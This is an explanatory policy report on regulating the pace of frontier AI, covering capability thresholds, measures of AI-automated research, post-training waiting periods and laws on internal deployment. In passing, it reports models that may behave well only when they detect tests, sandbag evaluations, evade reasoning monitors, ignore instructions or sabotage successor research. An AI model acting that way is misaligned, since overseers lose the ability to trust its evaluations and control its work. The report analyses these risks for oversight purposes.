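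As evidence, Kaplan gave scores from automated tests for misaligned behavior, where lower is better. Among four recent Claude models that had gone through similar later training, the score fell as the pretrained model got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak support for his argument because there are only four models, and Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognizing tests, so it may have behaved well because it detected that it was being tested. The comparison also doesn't test what happens when a company gives a small model far more reinforcement learning.

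Kaplan concedes that stronger pretraining has its own risk. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so monitors have less to read. Kaplan says developers can make the monitors stronger too, and he thinks limiting pretraining alone would be riskier. He may well be right, but Pachocki proposed "perplexity and other measurements," so Kaplan's objections apply most strongly to a simpler rule than the one OpenAI suggested.

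The two scientists also agree on much. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores measured after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also considers loss a much better guide to capability than training compute. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less training compute than the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's SB 53.

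### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI created the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to track progress across many benchmarks. Averaging the results wouldn't work, because some benchmarks are much harder than others and few models have taken all of them. The index therefore uses item response theory, a statistical method also used for school exams, as the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. In the usual form of the method:

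expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (A − D)))

A is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores rise with ability. If two benchmarks have difficulties of 150 and 170, and s is 0.1 for both, a model with an ability of 160 should score about 73 percent on the easier one and 27 percent on the harder one. A model tested on only one of them can still be placed on the same scale, but with less certainty.

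The index reflects gains from reinforcement learning that perplexity does not. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the top score accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024, roughly when leading companies turned to reasoning models. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that Anthropic's ECI progress has been about twice as fast since October 2025 as before.

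On Anthropic's own version of the index, its best internal model scored 175.8 in August 2026, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. Its best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. According to the notes titled *Epoch AI*, these scores aren't directly comparable with those on Epoch AI's public index, because Anthropic uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. A law that set a limit would therefore have to specify which version of the index it meant.

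A limit based on a general measure of capability would also have to account for uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI scored Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with a range from about 151.5 to 158.4. Anthropic's internal models gained about seven points, the width of that range, every two months between August and November. If the limit applied to the middle estimate, a developer could be two months or more past it before anyone was confident that it had been crossed. Applying the limit to the top of the range would be safer but would catch some models before they had actually reached it.

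Adding new benchmarks can also change the estimates for older models. Regulators could hold the scale constant by requiring that the scores of a few well-known models never change, but they would have to do this before companies had a financial stake in the result.

### Private tests

Kaplan thinks the index is harder to game than loss, because a company that wants a lower score has to make its product worse and lose customers, or lie, which auditors might discover. He seems too optimistic about public benchmarks, since a company could train a model to do badly on their questions and leave it just as useful for everything else.

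Private tests would make it harder for a company to lower a model's scores deliberately. If the company doesn't know the questions, it can't teach the model to fail only those, and weakening the model across whole subjects would hurt sales. The tests would have to be kept secret from the regulated company, so Anthropic's internal benchmarks wouldn't be enough for a limit on Anthropic. A government agency or outside evaluator could write new questions for each round and release old ones later so that others could check whether they were fair. The evaluator would also need a secure way to run the tests, because a company that hosts the model could otherwise record the questions. These measures wouldn't stop a model that recognizes tests from underperforming even when the company hasn't trained it to.

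### What each measure would cover

A perplexity limit would cover pretraining. Developers can measure the perplexity of checkpoints before reinforcement learning begins and stop the run if it gets too close to the limit. But a company with a model just above the limit could keep improving it by other means.

A limit on the ECI could cover any improvement, whether it came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or better tools, as long as the tests allowed the model to use those tools. But testers can't measure the final score until the company has made the improvement, so the company would have to test regularly during later training and stop some way below the limit.

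Neither measure covers how a model is used. A company could run thousands of copies of a model that was just within the limit and have them do AI research around the clock, and the model's score wouldn't change. Regulators could restrict the use of models with high scores, but to enforce the restrictions they would need records of what the models were doing.

A single limit will also come at the wrong time for some hazards. Suppose models can give serious help with biological weapons at 165 on the ECI and can run AI research without supervision at 185. A limit at 185 would come 20 points too late for biological weapons, while one at 165 would come 20 points early for AI research and also hold back a lot of harmless work. At the recent pace of Anthropic's internal models, 20 points is almost six months of progress.

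Specialized models make the problem worse. A small model trained mostly on genetic data might be dangerous in the hands of a biologist and still predict OpenAI's code very badly. Pachocki acknowledges a mild version of this in a footnote, where he says that predicting code is a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on. Companies also get no credit under a general limit for making a model safer in one area. If a developer removed dangerous biology from its training data, the model's overall score might hardly change, and the limit would apply just as if the developer had left it in.

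## Using AI inside a company to do AI research

A capability limit would still let a company use its best permitted model to help develop the next one. People who fear recursive self-improvement see this as the activity to regulate, so they need a workable definition of it.

Automated AI research, in which AI systems design, run and interpret experiments, can lead to recursive self-improvement (RSI). People use "RSI" in two ways. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines it as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems, which is already happening. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* uses it for a system that designs and develops its successor with no human intervention, which hasn't happened yet. Amodei calls this second kind "full RSI." A law that used the term without defining it could cover every frontier company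 under the first meaning, or none under the second.

### From filtering data to building a successor

In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei describes a spectrum of ways to use AI in AI research. At one end, AI companies have for years used models to make their chips' arithmetic more efficient and to write code that filters training data. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build another, without people intervening or understanding the process. Amodei wants a principled way to draw a line somewhere in between.

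OpenAI sorts its agents' work into six phases, using a framework from Epoch AI. The phases cover deciding what to study and how, preparing code and data, running experiments, and interpreting and reporting the results. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), agent use grew across the stages of research between January and August 2026, but agents rarely did high-level planning.

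People still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that by GPT-6.2 Astra in November, some researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said a person came up with the main idea, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

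Agents have done badly when they had to run a whole project. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which agents tried to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. They had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power and model access. The papers' human authors reviewed both results and rejected them. The experimenters say the agents proposed some impressive directions but abandoned them after trying them on poor or synthetic data, and never changed course after the first day. Two papers are a very small sample, the reviewers knew that AI had done the work, and companies have released stronger models since.

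Agents do much of the coding and monitoring, and people mostly decide what is worth trying, so AI is somewhere in the middle of Amodei's spectrum.

### Four places to draw the line

A rule could apply once AI does a certain share of a company's research, but the share depends on how regulators count. If they count tasks, an agent that checks a training run every ten minutes completes 144 a day, while a researcher who spends the day on one difficult idea may complete none. If they count hours, AI already did about 85 percent of the work at OpenAI in October, when its agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, even though people had most of the ideas.

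The share also has an uneven relationship to speed. If AI takes over a share *a* of the work and does it *s* times faster, and the rest goes no faster than before, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

If AI does half of the work ten times faster, research as a whole goes only 1.8 times faster, because people still have to do the other half. If AI does 90 percent of the work at that speed, research goes 5.3 times faster. A threshold set slightly too high could therefore miss most of the acceleration.

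A rule would address loss of control more directly if it required a person to approve each important decision, such as starting a large training run or changing what a model gets rewarded for. But approval can become a formality. In October, over 10 percent of OpenAI's researchers were running at least 16 agents at once. Someone who spent an eight-hour day checking 16 agents would have half an hour for each agent's full day of work. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, so half an hour may not be enough.

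A rule based on how much AI speeds up research would address pace directly, but that speed-up is very hard to measure. In a randomized trial in early 2025, experienced software developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI. When METR (2026) later repeated the trial, returning developers took about 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more, and new recruits took 4 percent less. The benefit could be much larger, because the developers and tasks that gained the most may have dropped out of the experiment.

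Asking people gives much higher numbers. In a METR (2026) survey, technical workers thought AI made them about three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how far such estimates had been from measured results in the past. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. That calculation assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with it. These estimates come from different people at different times, but a law that limited speed-up would clearly have to specify how to measure it.

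The remaining option is to restrict which models a company may use for research. The AI Futures Project suggests a limit on the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index as a more complicated alternative to its nine-month rule. The company would know the score before using the model, and nobody would have to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI. A general score could still miss a model that specializes in research. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 may be one. It scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, guesses that Anthropic deliberately didn't give Model 2 many general skills.

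### The AI Incident Reporting Act and company thresholds

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in June 2026. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would designate the models capable enough to pose significant risks, and their developers would have to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it. That would include evidence that a model can "autonomously accelerate the development of more powerful AI systems," according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. In the most serious cases, such as evidence that a model can improve itself autonomously, Commerce would have to notify congressional leaders within 48 hours.

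The word "autonomously" would exclude a lot of research that uses AI. If people direct the research and AI helps them do it twice as fast, a company could reasonably say it has nothing to report. But the bill depends on what a model can do, so a company would have to report a capable model even if it never used the model for research. The bill only requires companies to report, and a law that slowed them down would need tighter wording than this.

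The companies' own thresholds cover AI that speeds up research even when people direct the work. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rated a model "High" for self-improvement if it helped as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. It rated a model "Critical" if it was a superhuman AI researcher, or if AI was producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. Infobae reports that in a recent internal poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather have the latest internal model than a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model.

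Anthropic's threshold concerns "dramatic acceleration," which the company defined in 2025 as two years of progress in a single year, measured against the average rate from 2018 to 2024. Any definition like this needs a baseline, and a slower baseline period makes the threshold easier to cross.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the evaluators worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They had benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and they conducted about 15 interviews with key staff. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although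 AI companies give it access to their models and free usage.

On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR combined this with other evidence and judged that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This wider range is the evaluators' judgment, and they disagreed among themselves.

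METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes roughly 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If that's right, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast, depending on whether the effects of the different causes add or multiply. But the study was observational, so it couldn't compare Anthropic's progress with what it would have been without AI. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

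The measurement could be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI tends to improve fastest, and because Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Further automation could also make the current estimate too low. Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to weigh these possibilities. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged this drawback in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but thought the company had made the right decision.

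The acceleration is much clearer when scores for unreleased models are included. thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise continued at its old rate. A regulator who relied on public models would probably notice an acceleration months late, and so would need access to internal results to enforce a rule that depends on the speed of progress.

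### OpenAI's figures on unaided work

OpenAI measured how often agents finished research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 percent at launching them, and 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

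These are success rates on the tasks researchers chose to give to agents. As the agents improved, researchers may have given them harder work or learned which tasks to keep for themselves. OpenAI acknowledges that such changes could explain part of the rise. The figures also leave out work that nobody gave to an agent, so a 46 percent success rate doesn't mean that AI does 46 percent of OpenAI's research.

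OpenAI's pace of progress hasn't doubled along with its agents' success rate. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the capabilities index. Epoch AI estimates that the whole frontier has gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only about 17 percent higher, though the two versions of the index aren't strictly comparable. OpenAI may be getting less out of its agents than Anthropic is, or the benefits may take time to appear in finished models.

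How well people understand the research that AI does for them matters most for loss of control, but neither company's figures measure it. METR estimated the pace of progress without establishing how much of the work needed no human help, and OpenAI did roughly the reverse. The figures also don't show how much the newest model adds compared with one from a few months earlier, and the effect of a waiting period depends on that difference. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had said of Mythos 5 a few months before. METR considers those polls very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into their answers.

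### How a waiting period works

A waiting period restricts a model based on its age rather than its capability. For a fixed time after training, a company may test the model, sell it or use it for other work, but may not use it to improve later models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days for every frontier company, and the AI Futures Project's best guess for the length is nine months.

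| | Anthropic's practice | Amodei's proposed law | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 14 days, perhaps longer later | 60 to 90 days at first; an agency could extend it substantially | About nine months |
| Models covered | Those that advance the frontier | Frontier models with significantly greater capabilities | All models |
| Forbidden use | Research aimed at making future models more capable | Enhancing the capabilities of future frontier models | Conducting or assisting AI research |
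| Exemptions | Alignment, security and safety work | Work that doesn't enhance those capabilities | Ideally testing, safety research and monitoring |

The waiting period starts when training ends, but that date can be hard to determine. A company might finish pretraining in March and reinforcement learning in June, then keep adjusting the model until its release in August. In the meantime, staff could use checkpoints of the model for research. A rule that prohibited research use only "for 14 days after training" would not cover those checkpoints. The AI Futures Project's wording covers them, because it allows research use only of models "trained at least 9 months ago," and an unfinished model doesn't qualify.

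Drafters also have to decide which models count as new. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, including Model 2. By August 14, staff were using Model 2 heavily for coding and other work. A rule that covered only commercial products would not have applied to it. According to The Indian Express, Model 2's training ended in July, so a 14-day wait would have been over by August 14, while a 60-day wait would have lasted at least until the end of August.

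The forbidden use is harder to define. The rule would clearly forbid using the new model to write code for the next training run and clearly allow using it to write an accounting program. But suppose the model finds a way to make the company's chips run 10 percent more efficiently. Amodei puts such work at the mundane end of the spectrum, yet it would give the next model more computing power. A statute should list cases like this, since a company will otherwise decide them in its own favor.

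The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports Amodei's view that even a short delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. A waiting period also requires much less judgment about risk than letting officials block any model they consider too dangerous.

### Modelled delays

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much the shorter waits would delay two milestones. The earlier is AI that matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research, and the later is AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

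| Wait | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide distributions. The estimate for 60 to 90 days assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Lifland calls that generous, because Amodei's version would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities. The 14-day estimate assumes that Anthropic keeps the rule throughout the period of rapid progress.

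Each delay to automated research is only about as long as a single wait, even though many models would have to go through one. While a new model waits, the company continues its research with older ones.

Suppose each new generation of model takes six months of research at today's speed. Model 1 has just finished training, and using it would make research 1.5 times as fast as it is today. Model 2 would make research 2 times as fast as today, and Model 3 would make it 3 times as fast. If the company can use each model immediately, Model 2 takes 6 / 1.5 = 4 months, Model 3 takes 3 months and Model 4 takes 2 months, which is nine months in total.

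With a three-month wait, the company does half of the work for Model 2 with today's tools in the first three months. It then switches to Model 1 and finishes the other half in two months, so Model 2 arrives after five months instead of four. During Model 2's own three-month wait, the company works with Model 1, and the pattern repeats for later models.

| Months of research needed | No wait | Three-month wait | Nine-month wait |
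|---|---|---|---|
| From Model 1 to Model 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| From Model 2 to Model 3 | 3 | 3.75 | 5 |
| From Model 3 to Model 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 9 | 11.75 | 15 |

Models 1, 2 and 3 each wait for three months, or nine months in all, but Model 4 arrives only 2.75 months late. When a wait ends before the next model is ready, the delay it causes is:

wait × (1 − speed with the older model / speed with the new one)

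For Model 1, the delay is 3 × (1 − 1/1.5), or one month. With a wait of 14 days, the three delays add up to about 13 days. With a wait of nine months, the waits add up to 27 months, but the total delay is six months. Tripling the wait from three months to nine only roughly doubles the delay, because the company never needs more than the 18 months it would take to reach Model 4 with today's tools.

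The example leaves out the time it takes to train each model, any growth in computing power, and improvements to older models. It also assumes that better AI speeds up all of the research, though a shortage of chips might slow some of it. But the formula still shows why waiting periods delay research most when progress is fastest. If a new model makes research only 10 percent faster than the old one, a 90-day wait sets the research back about eight days. If it makes research ten times faster, the same wait sets it back 81 days.

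The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage, since people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be rapid should expect the rule to impose little burden. It also finds that, compared with minimum compute allocations, a waiting period allows faster progress at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones. This is a good reason to combine a waiting period with a cap on research compute, as elifland and romeo suggest in their comparison of the two.

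Lifland thinks 60 to 90 days is far too short, because making risks very small would take many years of slower progress. Even so, 14 days throughout the period of rapid progress would delay dangerous capabilities more than Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining.

### Ways around the wait

Exempting safety work would let companies use their newest model, which may be the best at finding flaws in the next one. But companies could present capabilities research as safety research, a problem with any limit on research. According to the AI Futures Project, one benefit of a waiting period is that it delays the point at which a model could sabotage research or align its successor to itself instead of to people. Exempting alignment work would weaken this benefit by giving the newest model early access to the research where sabotage would do the most harm. A narrower exemption could let the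 model search for flaws and monitor other systems, but not write the training code or choose the training data for its successor.

The AI Futures Project would drop the exemptions if companies abused them or if the exemptions made the rule too complicated. It also suggests allowing safety research only within its proposed allocation for published work.

A company could also keep its models from counting as "new" by releasing many small updates. Suppose a law covers any model that scores at least five points higher on a capability index than the one before it. Four updates of two points each would add eight points, and none of them would have to wait. The law could instead compare each update with the best model that has already completed its wait. The third update would then be six points ahead and have to wait. If the rule applied to all models, as the AI Futures Project proposes, it would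 not need a points threshold. Companies would then regularly save fixed copies of their models so that each copy could begin its wait.

Neither fix covers better use of old models. A company can get more work out of an old model without new training by improving the software that coordinates its agents or by running more copies. OpenAI's agents did eleven times as much work per researcher in October as in May. A waiting period doesn't limit this kind of growth, but a cap on research compute would.

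Work can also move outside the company. Once a developer has released a new model, a contractor could use it to write training code or create practice tasks, then sell them to the developer. Anthropic's wait covers only its own research, so it doesn't bind other companies that use its models. Amodei's proposal and the AI Futures Project's are better worded for this case because they restrict what the model may do, whoever is using it. But to enforce that restriction, someone would have to monitor how customers use the model.

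Anthropic covertly limited how well Claude Fable 5 could help with AI research, and AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage." Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company then walked the policy back. A law could impose the limit openly and on every frontier developer. That would remove the objection to secrecy, but it would still inconvenience customers who study AI for harmless reasons.

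Some leakage is probably unavoidable. An engineer who learns a clever method from a new model during permitted product work can't forget it when moving to a research project. Over fourteen days this hardly matters, but over nine months a company could transfer a lot of ideas this way.

### Who checks

Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between capabilities and safety work and that nobody outside the company is watching. The post compares the 14-day rule to written instructions for coding agents, which one of the author's agents ignored twice. Controls built into the software are more reliable. A company could block a new model's access to training code and data until the waiting period ends, and an auditor could check those permissions much more easily than the purpose of each conversation.

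Auditors would still have to examine some of the work. The AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to recognize AI research by looking at what a model is doing, though it expects the method to need several revisions. This seems practical, since OpenAI already sorts its agents' activity by phase of research and estimates how long each task would take a person. Auditors could use the same records, as long as the company doesn't choose which ones to hand over.

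The first area for action in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, is giving the government and the public more visibility into automated research. This visibility would be useful even if Congress never adopted a waiting period. thezvi warns that less cooperative companies could game reporting requirements, and says that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps another as its real policy. thezvi would like evaluators inside the companies to help judge whether such reports are good enough. These evaluators could also check compliance with a waiting period if they had access to the models' logs and permissions.

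### Giving the public a model first

AI companies usually have their best models before anyone else does, and use them to get further ahead. The AI Futures Project thinks that if companies had to wait before using a new model for AI research, the public would probably get the model before that research began. A company that had to wait nine months would have a strong reason to release the model and earn money from it in the meantime. Outside researchers could then study the model, and governments and businesses could prepare for what it can do, before it helped build anything stronger.

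This benefit depends on the length of the wait, because the rule doesn't require anyone to release anything. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026. Of waits of 14 days, 90 days and nine months, only the last would have given the public access to Mythos before Anthropic could use it for research. Model 2 would have had no public period. As of November, Anthropic had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models, so under its present practice it could start using a model for research after two weeks, before the public had access.

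A developer that couldn't use a new model in its own research would have more reason to sell it quickly, before its safeguards were ready. This could be dangerous if the model helps people build biological weapons. A long waiting period for internal use therefore makes a separate rule on release more important.

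## Release and wider deployment in current law

Most existing law on frontier AI begins to apply at release, when a company makes a model available to outsiders. Anyone drafting a separate release rule can therefore borrow existing definitions, although legislators wrote most of them to require companies to file reports, not to wait.

A company can release a model to four degrees: trusted testing, limited access, general access and open weights. In trusted testing, outside evaluators look for problems before customers get the model, as METR and Apollo Research do for OpenAI. California's SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

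| Degree of release | Who can use the model | Can the company take it back? | "Deployed" under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted testing | Outside evaluators | Yes | No |
| Limited access | Chosen customers | Yes | Yes |
| General access | Anyone who signs up | Yes, but users keep what it produced | Yes |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | No | Yes |

Under this definition, piloting a model with one customer and publishing its weights are the same kind of event, although a company can reverse only the pilot. The exception for testing also leaves unclear a case that matters for pacing, in which a contractor uses an unreleased model to write training code for its successor. This should count as deployment because the contractor isn't evaluating the model or developing it further, but a company could argue that both models belong to a single development project.

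### Why lawmakers start here

A release happens on a specific date, and a company that wants customers can't hide it. Users, researchers, journalists and competitors then start examining the model, so regulators can learn about problems even if the company tells them nothing. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper of MIT trace the emphasis on release to product law, which assumes that a company finishes developing a product before selling it and that harm comes from how customers use it.

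Starting at release also avoids burdening research. A company can try thousands of designs without filing anything, and officials have to review only the few models that reach customers. But regulators of other dangerous technologies step in earlier. Kwon and Casper point out that US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies have to submit detailed trial plans before they begin testing.

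### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the AI systems that companies build from them. Duties for a model begin with "placing on the market," which means first making it available in the EU. Duties for a system can also begin when a company puts it into service, which the Act defines to include supplying a system "for own use." Kwon and Casper conclude that a company running its own AI system inside the EU is probably covered even if it never sells the system.

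Two exemptions protect research, though the limits of both are still largely untested. The first covers research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. The second covers systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think that a company using AI to speed up its commercial model development shouldn't qualify for the scientific exemption, because the purpose is to make a product.

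An unreleased model can come under the Act by a less direct route. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Most internal agents would probably count as systems because they need tools and access to company infrastructure. However, recitals help courts interpret EU law but don't create duties by themselves, so a developer could dispute this reading.

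For the most capable models, some duties apply during development. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the EU's compute threshold, and it can learn this before training ends. Companies that sign the code of practice also agree to assess severe risks throughout a model's life, and to evaluate the model again when its training compute, the computing power used to run it or its access to tools passes certain points. They promise to continue only if they find the risks acceptable, but they write the criteria themselves. The Commission can restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the market.

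### California and New York

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act followed in December. The two laws are nearly identical. Both require a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model, and both place some duties on large developers before deployment. California defines large developers as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

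A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must review those assessments before deploying a model or using it "extensively internally," and send the state a confidential summary of its internal-use assessments every three months. Neither law requires a company to stop if an assessment is alarming. A company has to follow its own framework, so it would have to pause only if that framework committed it to pausing.

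Unlike California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. It also gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. SB 53 protects whistleblowers who work on catastrophic risks, but the RAISE Act doesn't.

### Two federal proposals

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators introduced in September 2025, would set the strictest rule on release. Developers of the largest models would have to give the Department of Energy code, training data and weights on request. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that a developer that didn't comply could not deploy its model, even as open source. But the bill defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer,"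 so the prohibition wouldn't apply to internal use.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cover more of a model's life. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. Its duties increase with the size of the developer:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report when deploying it, and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
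- A developer that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, with revenue above $50 million, would have to register before developing or operating a frontier model, undergo annual audits and send quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use.
- A developer with at least $10 billion in such spending and revenue above $5 billion would also need a licensed outside organization to assess its safety measures continually, including those for internal use.

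The bill would also allow the commerce secretary to suspend or restrict the development, internal use or deployment of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." An order could apply to particular purposes, so the secretary could bar a company from using a model for AI research but let it continue selling the model to hospitals. Of these laws and proposals, this one comes closest to creating a power to pace AI, but the power is temporary and meant for emergencies. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewals only if the secretary found that the danger remained. The risk would have to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

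The bill would weaken over time because officials could raise its threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. As training became more efficient, equally dangerous models would fall below the threshold and outside the law.

| Law or bill | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Report crossing the compute threshold; assess risks during development | Assess risks and report serious incidents, if the model is in scope | Report and assess; the Commission can stop it |
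| SB 53 (California) | Publish a safety framework | Assess and report quarterly | Report |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Register and publish a safety framework | Assess and report quarterly | Report |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | Provide materials on request | Provide materials on request | Stop unless the developer complies |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Register; officials could stop it in an emergency | Assess and report quarterly; officials could stop it in an emergency | Report; officials could stop it in an emergency |

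The FRONTIER Act may change before it gets a vote. The original bill would prevent states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws this provision is meant to cover. In November, Trahan released an outline of a new version that would leave stricter state laws in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on November 29 that the full text had not yet been released.

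### Three gaps on internal use

Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules, the two state laws and the AI Risk Evaluation Act in January 2026, before the FRONTIER Act existed. They found three ways an internal model could fall outside the oversight that lawmakers intended.

The first gap is scope. California and New York both require a review before a company uses a model "extensively internally," but neither state specifies whether "extensively" depends on the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. A company could therefore run a model for months and still call the work an experiment.

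Disclosures can also lag behind changes to internal models. Companies can change these models every day because no customers depend on a stable version. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes and connects to new tools throughout February. By March the system might be much more capable, but if the company considers each change minor, it does not have to make a new disclosure before the next quarterly summary.

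Officials still lack information about models used only inside a company. They can demand documents under the AI Risk Evaluation Act, but they first have to know that the company has something worth asking about. An internal model has no outside users to complain about it and no outside researchers to test it. Even the quarterly reports in California and New York are summaries, and officials have no independent way to check them against the underlying test results.

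The FRONTIER Act would narrow the information gap the most, because outside assessors would have access to the largest developers' records, staff and systems, and would report to the government at least every six months. It would do less about timing, because it defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is *deployed*. Commerce would write the criteria, so companies couldn't decide for themselves what counts, but retraining an internal model until it was far more capable wouldn't meet the definition.

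### The case that release is too late

Two nonprofits made this argument in 2025, before most of these laws existed. In January, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that testing a model just before release misses the dangers it poses once it is built. Someone could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or the model could act against its developer's intentions while doing internal work. METR wanted companies to test earlier and tell outsiders more about their unreleased models.

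Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors*, from April 2025, focused on what a company could do with a model nobody outside knew about. If AI took over much of the company's research, its capabilities could grow faster than staff could supervise, and governments might not notice. A company could also gain enormous economic or political power before anyone could object.

Internal models can be more dangerous than the versions customers get, as Kwon and Casper explain. In research, developers often use "helpful-only" models, which they train to comply with any request. An internal agent may also be able to read confidential code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. Internal use also affects later releases, because a company that uses its best model for research is deciding what the public will get next and how soon.

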